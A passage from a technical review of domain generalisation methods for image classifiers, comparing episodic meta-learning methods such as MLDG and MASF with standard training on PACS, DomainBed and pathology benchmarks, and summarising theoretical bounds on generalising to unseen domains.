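| Training | Accuracy on PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 71.70 |
| Episodes only | 72.52 |
| Extra losses only | 73.88 |
| Episodes and extra losses | 75.21 |

The losses alone provide 2.2 of the 3.5 points, and adding episodes provides the other 1.3. Repeated runs differed little, so this is some evidence that the episodes help. However, "episodes only" is the team's own version of MLDG, and it lowered accuracy on sketches from 61.1% to 59.9%, whereas sketches showed the largest gain in the original MLDG experiments.

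In Epi-FCR, the loss for the feature extractor added 1.6 points, the loss for the classifier added 0.5, and the random classifier added the remaining 1.2. Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, found that a similar idea works without episodes. They fixed AlexNet's last layer at random values and trained the rest in the standard way. Accuracy rose from 67.74% to 70.00%, almost exactly MLDG's score, and most of the gain again came from sketches. But they started this network from the weights of their trained baseline, so extra training may explain part of the improvement.

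### Smaller gains with stronger networks

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with ResNet-18 at 79.1% for standard training, 80.7% for MLDG and 81.5% for Epi-FCR. Gradient reversal, which uses no episodes, reached 80.8%. MAML reached 80.6% even without the further training it is designed for. These scores are too close to show that any one episode design is better.

The accuracy gain from MASF shrank as the network improved, from 3.5 points with AlexNet to 1.8 with ResNet-18 and 1.5 with ResNet-50. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-50 raised accuracy under standard training by 9.4 points, far more than MASF added to either network.

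### Brain scans from four centres

Dou and colleagues also applied MASF to magnetic resonance images of the brain from four clinical centres with different scanners and scanning protocols. The network labelled each pixel as grey matter, white matter, fluid or background. They measured the overlap with the correct regions by the Dice score:

Dice = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

P is the set of pixels the network assigns to a tissue, and G is the set that truly belongs to it. A score of 100% means the two sets are identical.

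| Unseen centre | Standard training (%) | MASF (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.09 | 89.82 | 0.73 |
| B | 90.41 | 91.71 | 1.30 |
| C | 94.30 | 94.50 | 0.20 |
| D | 88.62 | 89.51 | 0.89 |

MASF helped at every centre, but by only 0.8 points on average, and the published table does not show how much repeated runs varied.

A network trained on images from centre D scored 94.29% there, and standard training on the other three centres scored 5.67 points lower. MASF recovered 0.89 points, or 16% of that loss. The choice of training data mattered much more than MASF did. Networks trained at a single other centre scored 76.3% (A), 88.4% (B) and 73.5% (C) on images from D, so pooling all three was far better than using A or C alone, but barely better than using B.

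### Tissue images and CT scans

Li, Qi and colleagues tested ETTA-SE, the task-augmentation method, on telling epithelium from stroma in four collections of microscope images. Three collections are stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), like BreaKHis, and the fourth uses immunohistochemistry, which marks particular proteins with antibodies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs with AlexNet.

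| Unseen collection | Organ and stain | Standard | MLDG | Epi-FCR | MASF | ETTA-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGH | Breast, H&E | 90.43 | 91.13 | 91.49 | 92.43 | 93.51 |
| NKI | Breast, H&E | 89.62 | 89.98 | 90.15 | 90.32 | 91.95 |
| IHC | Bowel, immunohistochemistry | 86.48 | 86.68 | 87.56 | 88.37 | 90.32 |
| NCH | Bowel, H&E | 87.17 | 87.69 | 88.02 | 89.52 | 91.28 |
| Average | | 88.43 | 88.85 | 89.31 | 90.16 | 91.77 |

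This resembles a change of microscope more closely than PACS does, although the organ, stain, scanner and institution partly change together. Patient overlap is less of a concern than with BreaKHis, because the training and test images come from different institutions. The share of lost accuracy recovered is unknown, because the researchers do not report accuracy on new images from the training collections.

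ETTA-SE gained 3.3 points and MLDG gained 0.4. But when the team tested ETTA-SE one component at a time, the version with ordinary episodes, which is essentially MLDG, averaged 89.48%, compared with 88.85% for MLDG itself. On the NCH collection, these two versions of MLDG differed by 2.1 points. So the implementation of an existing method can matter as much as the choice between methods.

Mixed task sampling scored 1.0 point higher than ordinary episodes, and the two alignment losses added another 1.3 points. On the unfamiliar stain, ordinary episodes alone scored 86.17%, slightly below standard training.

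The team also had networks outline the liver in CT scans from four public collections. ETTA-SE raised the average Dice score from 86.0% to 90.2%, and MASF reached 89.5%. MLDG averaged 86.4% and did worse than standard training on two collections. The public descriptions of these collections omit how the scans were acquired, so the gains cannot be linked to a particular change in imaging.

### The same baseline with different scores

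Standard training with AlexNet on PACS should give roughly the same result whoever runs it. *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues, 2019) lists each earlier paper's own score for standard training beside the score for that paper's new method. The 2019 paper's method, JiGen, also trains the network to reassemble shuffled images. The table combines the 2019 paper's list with results from three other papers.

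| New method | Standard training in the same paper (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIDDG | 65.27 | 68.88 |
| Low-rank network, from the PACS paper | 67.05 | 69.21 |
| MLDG | 67.24 | 70.01 |
| Fixed random last layer | 67.74 | 70.00 |
| Epi-FCR | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| D-SAM | 70.52 | 71.20 |
| JiGen | 71.52 | 73.38 |
| MASF | 71.70 | 75.21 |

The baselines differ by up to 6.4 points, almost twice the largest gain over standard training reported for MLDG, Epi-FCR or MASF. Dou and colleagues' standard training baseline scored higher than five of the new methods in the table, including MLDG.

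Training settings probably explain much of this. The learning rate was 0.0005 in the MLDG experiments, 0.001 for Epi-FCR and 0.00001 for MASF. Batch sizes differed too, and Carlucci and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped their training images. When Boulton and Hall copied the main MLDG settings, their baseline came within half a point of the one in the MLDG paper.

The data also varied. *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain* (2020) notes that the official division of PACS into training and validation images changed after MetaReg was published. MetaReg's published score was 72.62%, but Li, Zhang and colleagues obtained 69.9% when they reran it on the official division.

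Copying scores from one paper to another is therefore risky. The MLDG scores in the Epi-FCR paper's AlexNet comparison match the original ones after rounding, so they appear to be copied. Against the Epi-FCR paper's baseline, MLDG seems to gain 1.3 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning the method is not always easy either. *Discriminative Adversarial Domain Generalization with Meta-learning based Cross-domain Validation* (2020) reports finding only demonstration code for MLDG, so it uses its own implementation. Its AlexNet baseline was 69.55%, which also differs from those in the table.

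### Batch normalisation

Unlike AlexNet, ResNet has batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by an average and a spread. The layers compute both from the current batch during training and use stored values during testing. A developer therefore also has to choose whether to keep the stored values from ImageNet or replace them with values from the source domains. Neither set necessarily suits the target domain.

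Using ResNet-18 on PACS, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that standard training scored 79.1% with the ImageNet values and 75.7% with values from the source domains. This 3.4-point difference is larger than the 2.4 points that Epi-FCR gained. They measured that gain against the higher score. Against the lower one, it would have been 5.8 points.

Seo, Suh and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Optimize Domain Specific Normalization for Domain Generalization*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Their ResNet-18 scored 80.34% when they left the batch normalisation layers unchanged and 78.86% when they trained them on the source domains. They used the lower score as the baseline for their own method, which reached 85.11%. This was a gain of 6.3 points, but it would have been 4.8 points against the higher score.

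Episodic methods also show little gain over the better baseline. With ResNet-18, the baseline is 0.7 points below the published score for MASF and 1.2 points below that for Epi-FCR. With ResNet-50, Seo and colleagues measured 82.48% for standard training, compared with MASF's earlier score of 82.67%.

These results do not mean that ImageNet values are always the right choice. They describe photographs, and microscope images may need different ones.

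### What an inventor's comparison can establish

An inventor's comparison can show that an idea helps in one setup. Dou and colleagues, for example, trained their VLCS baseline with the same settings as MASF, so MASF's gain on VLCS is unlikely to come from a different learning rate. But settings that suit MASF may not suit standard training, and searching for better ones could raise the baseline's accuracy. New methods also tend to have more settings to adjust, such as the three loss weights in Epi-FCR, which standard training doesn't have.

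Such comparisons therefore cannot show that a method beats an equally well-tuned baseline. The problem is widespread in medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined a representative set of papers and found that more than 80% of those introducing a method claimed it outperformed others. In 86% of the classification papers, the estimated probability that such a claim was false exceeded 5%. These claims may still be true, but the published results left more than a small chance of error.

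A fairer test gives every method the same network, data and opportunity for tuning. Yeom and colleagues reprint PACS results from such a test, in which standard training scores slightly higher than MLDG.

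## Independent re-tests under one protocol

Researchers with no new method to promote have compared MLDG with standard training several times, giving both the same network, data and tuning budget, and found no consistent advantage for MLDG. The first test used photographs and drawings, and later ones added microscope images from different hospitals. None tested on a magnification absent from the training data, and none included Epi-FCR, MASF or ETTA-SE, so MLDG is the only one of the four methods that has been independently re-tested.

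### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, public code that runs many training methods under identical conditions. They released it in 2020 with nine methods and expanded it to fourteen for a conference paper in 2021. It uses seven datasets, two of which consist of coloured or rotated handwritten digits. The others are PACS, VLCS, Office-Home (everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs), TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras at different locations) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles).

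For each method and each held-out domain, the program drew 20 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and any method-specific loss weights. It trained one network with each combination and then picked one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time. Their error estimates therefore include variation due to luck in tuning, which repeated runs with fixed settings leave out. The study required training 58,000 networks.

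Except on the digits, every method used ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and the same random crops, flips and colour changes. These choices affect accuracy considerably. For example, with augmented images, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of standard training on the five photo and drawing datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%.

### Three ways to pick a model

DomainBed compares three rules for choosing among the 20 networks without knowing how they will perform on the target. One rule, training-domain validation, picks the network that is most accurate on held-back images from the source domains, which assumes that the target resembles those domains. Another, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, picks the settings that work best on a source domain left out of training, then retrains on all the sources.

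The oracle rule selects models using labelled images from the target domain. A developer would not have these images in practice, but the rule indicates how much improved model selection could help. To limit its advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied it only to the final weights of each run. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Selection rule | Standard, PACS | Standard, TerraIncognita | Standard, seven sets | MLDG, seven sets |
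|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5 | 46.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 83.0 | 41.4 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Oracle | 86.7 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

On TerraIncognita, changing only the model-selection rule shifts the accuracy of standard training by up to 11.6 points. Choosing settings on target images could therefore produce a large reported gain unrelated to the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to select a model.

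### MLDG and standard training in DomainBed

The next table compares the two methods under training-domain validation. The values after ± are standard errors over the three repetitions.

| Dataset | Standard training (%) | MLDG (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | −0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.4 | −0.3 |
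| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | +0.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.7 ± 0.9 | +1.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.1 | +0.3 |

Without DomainNet, standard training averages 70.9% and MLDG averages 71.0%. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points, so MLDG's true average gain is unlikely to be much more than a point.

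The test is much weaker for a single dataset. The difference on TerraIncognita has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could miss a real gain of the size reported for unseen magnifications, 0.4 to 2 points. The apparent gain on TerraIncognita was also absent from the same project's 2020 version, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 47.2% for standard training and 46.1% for MLDG.

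Other published gains disappeared too. RSC, a method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, scored 87.8% on PACS in its original paper but 85.2% under the common protocol, slightly less than standard training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over standard training for any method, and they write that none gained more than one point on average under any selection rule. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, is the one exception to that limit in their results. It scored 65.0% under leave-one-domain-out selection, against 63.2% for standard training. That gap was only 0.1 points in the 2020 version.

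The methods perform similarly partly because of how the test is designed. Many methods reduce to standard training when the weight of their extra loss is close to zero, so a random search can find settings at which they behave almost identically. A tie therefore means that the search found no settings clearly better than standard training, though the extra loss may still have an effect.

### What better tuning alone gained

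DomainBed tuned the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, but it stopped training after fairly few steps and always used the same starting weights. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) changed both but kept the loss function of standard training. They trained until accuracy on held-back source images stopped improving, then retrained on all the source images. They started from ImageNet weights trained with stronger augmentation, and for the final network they averaged the weights over the course of training instead of using the last ones.

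| Training | Office-Home | PACS | DomainNet | TerraIncognita | VLCS | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDG | 66.8 | 84.9 | 41.2 | 47.7 | 77.2 | 63.6 |
| Standard | 67.6 | 84.2 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 77.3 | 64.2 |
| ERM++ | 74.7 | 89.8 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 78.0 | 68.9 |

The improved recipe, ERM++, gained 4.7 points on average, more than the MLDG, Epi-FCR or MASF papers reported over their own baselines on PACS. ERM++ averaged 67.6% with the older starting weights, so better weights explain only 1.3 of those points. Retraining on the held-back images added 1.2 points on average and 5 points on DomainNet.

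Averaging the weights contributed most, 3.0 points according to the published averages. (The accuracy listed for PACS without averaging, 72.3%, is probably a misprint for 82.3%, since only the higher figure fits the published average.)

The MLDG scores come from DomainBed, and nobody applied the same improvements to MLDG. An MLDG network with averaged weights and longer training might also reach 69%. Two other methods were tested with the improved recipe, and their advantage shrank. DIWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, gained 3.8 points over ordinary standard training but 0.4 over ERM++. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those it learned in pretraining, gained 1.7 points over ordinary standard training and 0.5 over ERM++. Much of the benefit of these methods overlaps with the benefit of better training.

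The choice of optimiser can matter as much. In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet on PACS in the standard way. Average accuracy was 65.4% with the Adam optimiser, 71.1% with plain stochastic gradient descent, and 73.3% when they also augmented the images. The first two figures span almost exactly the range of AlexNet baselines in the papers that introduced domain generalisation methods. The third exceeds the published scores of MLDG and Epi-FCR, but Sivaprasad and colleagues selected their models using target images, which inflates the result.

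They also suggest why standard training does well. When several domains are present, the features that help in all of them are often the easiest way to lower the pooled loss, so a network learns them through standard training alone. To test this, they added source domains one at a time while holding the number of training images constant, and accuracy on the unseen PACS style rose.

### Thirty methods on tissue images

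Tests on drawings and wildlife photographs are very different from tests on a new scanner, so Zamanitajeddin and colleagues adapted the DomainBed code to pathology and compared 30 methods on three tasks, in a study they revised in November 2025. In the first, a network had to find breast cancer metastases in Camelyon17 patches from a hospital left out of training, with each of the five hospitals left out in turn. The second used MIDOG22, where the network had to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes in a type of tumour absent from its training data.

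The third task used HISTOPANTUM, a new collection of 281,142 patches from cancers of the bowel, womb, ovary and stomach. The network had to recognise tumour tissue in a type of cancer missing from its training data. This shift is partly biological, so Camelyon17 is the closest of the three tasks to a pure change of imaging conditions.

Every method used ResNet-50. For each held-out domain, the researchers drew three random combinations of settings, compared with DomainBed's 20, and ran each three times. They selected models by training-domain validation. With 14 held-out domains and 30 methods, this took 3,780 runs. They then repeated everything on small subsets of the data, for a total of 7,560 runs.

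The table gives F1 scores on the full datasets. Both missed positives and false alarms lower F1. A classifier that labelled every Camelyon17 patch a tumour would score about 67%.

| Training | Camelyon17 | MIDOG22 | HISTOPANTUM | Average (%) | Rank of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 1 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 2 |
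| ARM | 94.5 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 85.5 | 3 |
| Standard | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 17 |
| MLDG | 94.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 21 |

MLDG did not beat standard training on any task. On Camelyon17, standard training came third and MLDG seventh. On MIDOG22, standard training came joint eighth and MLDG joint 18th. On HISTOPANTUM, both came joint 24th.

The third-placed method, ARM, also uses meta-learning, but to learn how to adjust its predictions to a batch of unlabelled images from the new domain. Because it needs these images at the time of use, ARM falls between domain generalisation and domain adaptation. Its high rank comes entirely from HISTOPANTUM, where it beat standard training by 11 points. It did worse than standard training on the other two tasks.

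The small datasets cast doubt on that lead. They contain 1% of Camelyon17, 30% of MIDOG22 and 3% of HISTOPANTUM.

| Training | Small Camelyon17 | Small MIDOG22 | Small HISTOPANTUM | Average (%) | Rank of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 93.2 | 71.1 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 1 |
| Stain augmentation | 88.4 | 72.2 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 3 |
| Standard | 85.8 | 72.6 | 87.3 | 81.9 | 8 |
| ARM | 85.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 | 81.1 | 13 |
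| MLDG | 86.6 | 71.5 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 17 |

Standard training scored 87.3% with 3% of the HISTOPANTUM patches, almost 10 points more than with all of them. More data should not make a well-tuned classifier so much worse. The longer training on the full set may have made the networks overfit to the source cancers, or the three random settings may have happened to suit the small set better. The full-data baseline was therefore far below what standard training can reach. ARM beat standard training by 11 points on the full set but trailed it by one point on the small set.

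MLDG beat standard training in only one of the six comparisons, by 0.8 points on the small version of Camelyon17. On the small version of HISTOPANTUM, it scored 3.1 points lower.

Scores often depended more on the held-out domain than on the method. On MIDOG22, the average F1 score was 77% for skin tumours in dogs and 66% for human neuroendocrine tumours, which differ from the other domains in tissue, scanner and class balance. Domains that were hard for one method tended to be hard for the others.

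### Why pretraining and stain augmentation came out ahead

Both of the leading entries are forms of standard training. One changes the starting weights and the other changes the images.

For the pretrained version, Zamanitajeddin and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on 19 million unlabelled tissue patches, then trained it in the standard way. The pretraining method, Barlow Twins, trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same patch. This exposes the network to many stains and tissue types before it is trained on labelled data.

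Pretraining's average lead over standard training on the full data was 5.1 points, but nearly all of that comes from HISTOPANTUM. The pretraining patches and HISTOPANTUM both come from TCGA, which Zamanitajeddin and colleagues say makes the comparison closer to domain adaptation. The small version of Camelyon17 provides cleaner evidence because its slides come from Dutch hospitals rather than TCGA. Pretraining raised the F1 score there from 85.8% to 93.2%. It made no difference when all the labelled patches were used, so its main benefit on that task was to make up for having fewer labels.

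Stain augmentation directly imitates the expected shift by separating each training image into its two dyes, changing the strength of each at random and recombining them. The same tissue appears in many shades with the same label, so colour becomes a poor guide to the diagnosis. On the full datasets, stain augmentation beat standard training by 0.7 points on Camelyon17, 1.3 on MIDOG22 and 9.7 on HISTOPANTUM. The HISTOPANTUM gain was only 0.1 points on the small set, so the weak baseline probably exaggerates the 9.7-point figure.

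Stain normalisation, which instead recolours every image to match a reference, was less reliable. It scored 4.5 points above standard training on the small version of Camelyon17 but 2.5 points below it on the full version. Neither technique would address a change in magnification. The equivalent for that is resizing the training images to many scales.

More recent evidence also favours pretraining. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology foundation models with ordinary ResNets under eleven realistic image disturbances and on test folds chosen to differ from the training data. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalised better. Size helped only up to a point. Medium-sized models such as UNI2 and Virchow2 matched or outperformed larger ones.

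### Camelyon17 under the WILDS split

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) used the DomainBed code to compare 16 methods on datasets including Camelyon17, for which they kept the fixed hospital split from *WILDS*. As in the *WILDS* experiments, they chose models by accuracy on a hospital that supplied no training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the best score among all the alternatives to standard training.

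| Dataset | Standard | MLDG | ARM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Office-Home | 63.3 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 42.6 | 27.4 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 | 91.2 | 93.5 | 95.5 |

In the original *WILDS* experiment, standard training had reached only 70.3% at the unseen hospital. That network started from random weights, whereas the DomainBed code normally starts from ImageNet weights and augments the images. These differences probably explain most of the 24-point gap. No alternative method on Camelyon17 gained more than 0.8 points over the stronger baseline, but only about 5% of the patches were misclassified, so there was little room for improvement.

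MLDG finished last on all four datasets, but these scores probably don't reflect how well the method works. It trailed standard training by 15 points on TerraIncognita, where DomainBed had found the two about equal. Li, Zhang and colleagues had also measured 80.7% for MLDG on PACS with a fairly small network. MLDG can reduce to standard training, so it should not fall this far behind. A fault in the re-test's code or an unsuitable range of settings is a more likely cause.

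### Aligning hospitals in a foundation model

The most recent positive result comes from Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026). In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, they fine-tuned two foundation models, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, so that patches of the same class have similar features whichever hospital they come from. They tested their own method, so this is not a neutral re-test, but the idea is old and earlier benchmarks included versions of it.

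The training objective adds a penalty to the classification loss:

average classification loss + λ · average discrepancy over all pairs of source hospitals

The discrepancy, called local maximum mean discrepancy (LMMD), compares the features of two hospitals class by class, which keeps a difference in the mix of diagnoses from counting as a difference between hospitals. In its simplest form, it is the squared distance between the two hospitals' average features for a class. If adenocarcinoma patches have average features of (2, 1) at one hospital and (2, 3) at another, the discrepancy is 4, and training moves the averages closer together. The full version also compares other aspects of the two distributions. Vardi and colleagues set λ to 1.5 throughout.

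The generalisation test used 300 patches from each of six hospitals. In each of the 15 possible combinations, the network trained on four hospitals and then had to tell two types of lung cancer apart at the other two. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Training | UNI (%) | CONCH-v1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, same hospital | 82.96 | 83.03 |
| Simple classifier, unseen hospitals | 81.61 | 80.45 |
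| With stain normalisation (Reinhard) | 79.82 | 80.01 |
| With stain normalisation (Macenko) | 78.84 | 76.66 |
| Fine-tuning with LMMD | 83.79 | 82.46 |

The gains over the simple classifier are 2.2 and 2.0 points. For CONCH-v1.5, the gain is 78% of the drop. For UNI, the gain is larger than the drop of 1.35 points, so the method must have done more than remove the effect of the hospital.

The new method may beat the baseline because it fine-tunes the foundation model to the task, whereas the baseline is a linear classifier on frozen features. Vardi and colleagues do not report a run with the same fine-tuning and λ set to zero, which would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the alignment loss. They did try LMMD with a small trainable layer on top of UNI's frozen features. This scored 82.5%, compared with 81.6% for the original features and 83.8% for the full method. The alignment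 loss may therefore add up to about one percentage point, but the extra layer could account for some of that.

MMD, a simpler loss of this family, did poorly in two earlier benchmarks. It ranked 28th of 30 in the pathology benchmark, and in DomainBed it averaged 63.3% against 66.6% for standard training, mainly because it failed on DomainNet. Aligning class by class and starting from a foundation model may make this kind of loss work better, but nobody has yet tested this under a neutral protocol.

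The same approach gained 3.2 to 10.8 points across two cancers and both models when it also used unlabelled images from the target hospital, which makes it domain adaptation. The gain depends on the class mix. For lung cancer with UNI, it fell from 6.0 points to 1.7 when 70% of the target images belonged to one class. Even so, a hospital that can collect a few hundred unlabelled patches has more to gain from using them than from any method in these tests that doesn't use them.

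### Objections to the benchmarks

Supporters of domain generalisation can reply that the benchmarks contain too few domains for a network to learn what stays constant. Most of the DomainBed datasets have four. DomainNet has six, and MLDG beat standard training there by 0.3 to 1.3 points, in both versions of the study and under all three selection rules. But it led just as consistently on Office-Home, which has only four domains, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. MLDG trails a stronger baseline on both datasets. Teterwak and colleagues list 44.0% on DomainNet and 67.6% on Office-Home for standard training, against 41.2% and 66.8% for MLDG, and ERM++ scores well above both methods. None of these tests compares MLDG with standard training on dozens or hundreds of domains, so the objection remains open for data of that kind.

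Ye and colleagues raise a different one, that researchers lump together two kinds of shift which need different remedies. They consider features z that do not determine the label, such as the colour of a stain. Let p describe the training data and q the test data. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features found on one side only:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two

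Correlation shift measures how far the link between feature and label changes:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both

If every training slide is pale and every test slide is dark, the diversity shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and the correlation shift is zero. Suppose instead that half the slides in each set are dark. In the training set, 90% of dark slides and 10% of pale slides are malignant, and in the test set these percentages are swapped. The diversity shift is then zero and the correlation shift is 0.8. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

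By this measure, PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 all show mainly diversity shift. A change of magnification probably does too, since the share of malignant images in BreaKHis hardly changes. Even on these four datasets alone, the methods improved little on standard training. The largest gain on any one dataset was 1.3 points, and the best average gain was 0.6.

MLDG does no better under correlation shift. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reprints earlier benchmark results for two datasets with this kind of shift. On the coloured digits, MLDG scored 58.4% and standard training 58.5%. On photographs of objects in unusual surroundings, MLDG scored 66.6% and standard training 72.1%. The photograph result comes from Ye and colleagues' experiments, so the same doubts about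 their version of MLDG apply.

MLDG and standard training had exactly the same average under the oracle rule, which removes most of the risk that poor model selection hides a real advantage. Leave-one-domain-out selection suits MLDG best in principle, because it evaluates a network on a held-out domain, as each MLDG episode does. Under that rule, MLDG led by 0.8 points on average, nearly all of it from a 4.8-point lead on TerraIncognita. In the 2020 version of the study, MLDG was 0.4 points behind on that dataset under the same rule.

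Pretraining creates a further difficulty, because the pretraining data may include images similar to those in the target domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which leak less information about the test data, and testing each network on several unseen domains. Teterwak and colleagues sampled 200 images per dataset and found that about 9% of the PACS images and 8% of the Office-Home images also appeared in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images typical of those used for pretraining. They found no duplicates for TerraIncognita or for pathology patches from *WILDS*. On those patches, ERM++ still improved from 89.4% to 95.9% when they replaced ResNet-50 with a transformer pretrained on 142 million images, so prior exposure to the test images cannot be the only benefit.

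Sivaprasad and colleagues think the usual test is too easy because every class appears in every source domain. They propose leaving out a different domain for each class, so that a network might see horses in every style except sketches and dogs in every style except photographs. The style then becomes a misleading clue to the class. Their method for hiding domain-specific features improved on standard training by about 8% on average in this version of PACS. The set-up resembles a training set in which some hospitals supplied only certain diagnoses, but only the method's inventors have reported this result.

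### Gains that recur across tests

CORAL has the best record of the methods that use domain labels, and its gains are clearest on Office-Home. There it beat standard training by 1.1 to 2.8 points in both versions of DomainBed under every selection rule, and Ye and colleagues found a gain of 0.5 points. On Camelyon17, it gained half a point in the pathology benchmark but lost half a point in Ye and colleagues' test, so the advantage does not hold when the hospital changes.

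The gain on the coloured digits is much larger and appears in both versions of DomainBed. A digit's colour predicts its label, but the relation differs between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every source domain. Under oracle selection, it scored 70.2% in the first version and 67.7% in the second, about 10 to 12 points above standard training. Under training-domain validation, the advantage was at most half a point, because held-back source images share the misleading colours and this rule therefore favours networks that rely on them. A developer would need labelled target images to choose the right settings, and could then train on those images instead.

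When the scanner, stain or hospital changes, the gains that more than one team has found come from stronger networks and broader pretraining, followed by ordinary training on all the source images. One large benchmark provides good evidence for stain augmentation. No gain from MLDG over standard training has been reproduced by a different team or against a better-tuned baseline.

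## What theory says about generalising to unseen conditions

No method can guarantee its accuracy on a target that may differ from the sources in any way. Theorems on domain generalisation therefore assume some link between the sources and the target. They often assume that the source and target conditions are random draws from one larger collection. Others assume that the target is a mixture of the sources, or close to them. A theorem's assumption matters as much as its conclusion, because a change of magnification satisfies some of these assumptions and violates others.

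### The number of domains as a sample size

In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) model data collection as drawing n source domains at random from a distribution over all possible domains, then drawing m labelled images from each. The goal is a classifier f with a low L(f), its average loss on a new domain from the same distribution. They assume that losses range from 0 to 1 and that the correct label for a given image is the same in every domain.

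Let f̂ be the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training images, which is what standard training looks for. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest L among all those the network could represent. Averaged over random choices of training data,

L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ 2R_images + 2R_domains

The left side is the excess error, which comes from limited data rather than the limits of the network. The terms on the right are Rademacher complexities, which measure how easily the network can fit noise. To compute R_images, we give each training image a random plus or minus sign. The complexity is high if some choice of weights produces large losses on the "plus" images and small ones on the "minus" images. R_domains is computed the same way, but with one sign for each domain.

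For typical models, R_images shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mn) and R_domains in proportion to 1/√n. With three BreaKHis magnifications of about 2,000 images each, these factors are 0.013 and 0.58. Quadrupling the number of images per magnification would halve the first factor but leave the second unchanged. Halving the second would require twelve magnifications.

The figure of 0.013 is too optimistic because the theorem assumes independent images, and the images in BreaKHis come from only 82 patients. Even if each patient counted as a single image, the rate would be about 0.11, still far below 0.58.

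Three magnifications give no useful guarantee for a modern network. A network that can recognise the magnification could in principle classify every image correctly at some magnifications and incorrectly at others, in any combination. R_domains is then 1/2, and twice that is 1, the largest possible loss. The four magnifications are also not random draws, because they come from a standard set of lenses. Hospitals fit the assumption of random sampling better, although developers usually use whichever hospitals will share their data.

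Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, derive a bound with a term that shrinks only as the number of domains grows, however many images each supplies. When they trained networks on one, two and three source domains, more sources usually narrowed the gap between error on the unseen domain and error on the training images, though not for photos in PACS. Sivaprasad and colleagues' experiment, which held the number of images constant, also suggests that adding source domains helps generalisation.

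### Average error and worst-case error

A low average error can hide failures in particular domains. If the average is 10%, a quarter of domains could still have an error of 40%. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, therefore measure the share of domains in which the error exceeds a threshold τ. They assume that at least one available classifier stays below the threshold by a margin α in every domain. They make no other assumption about how the domains resemble one another.

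One example compares two classification rules. Rule A misclassifies 30% of cases in every domain. Rule B makes no errors in half the domains and misclassifies 50% of cases in the rest, so its average error is 25%. With many source domains, standard training produces B because its average error is lower. A developer who needs an error of at most 30% in every domain would want A.

Dwork and colleagues propose choosing the classifier that minimises the highest error in any source domain. With only three source domains, the result of either kind of training depends on which domains are included.

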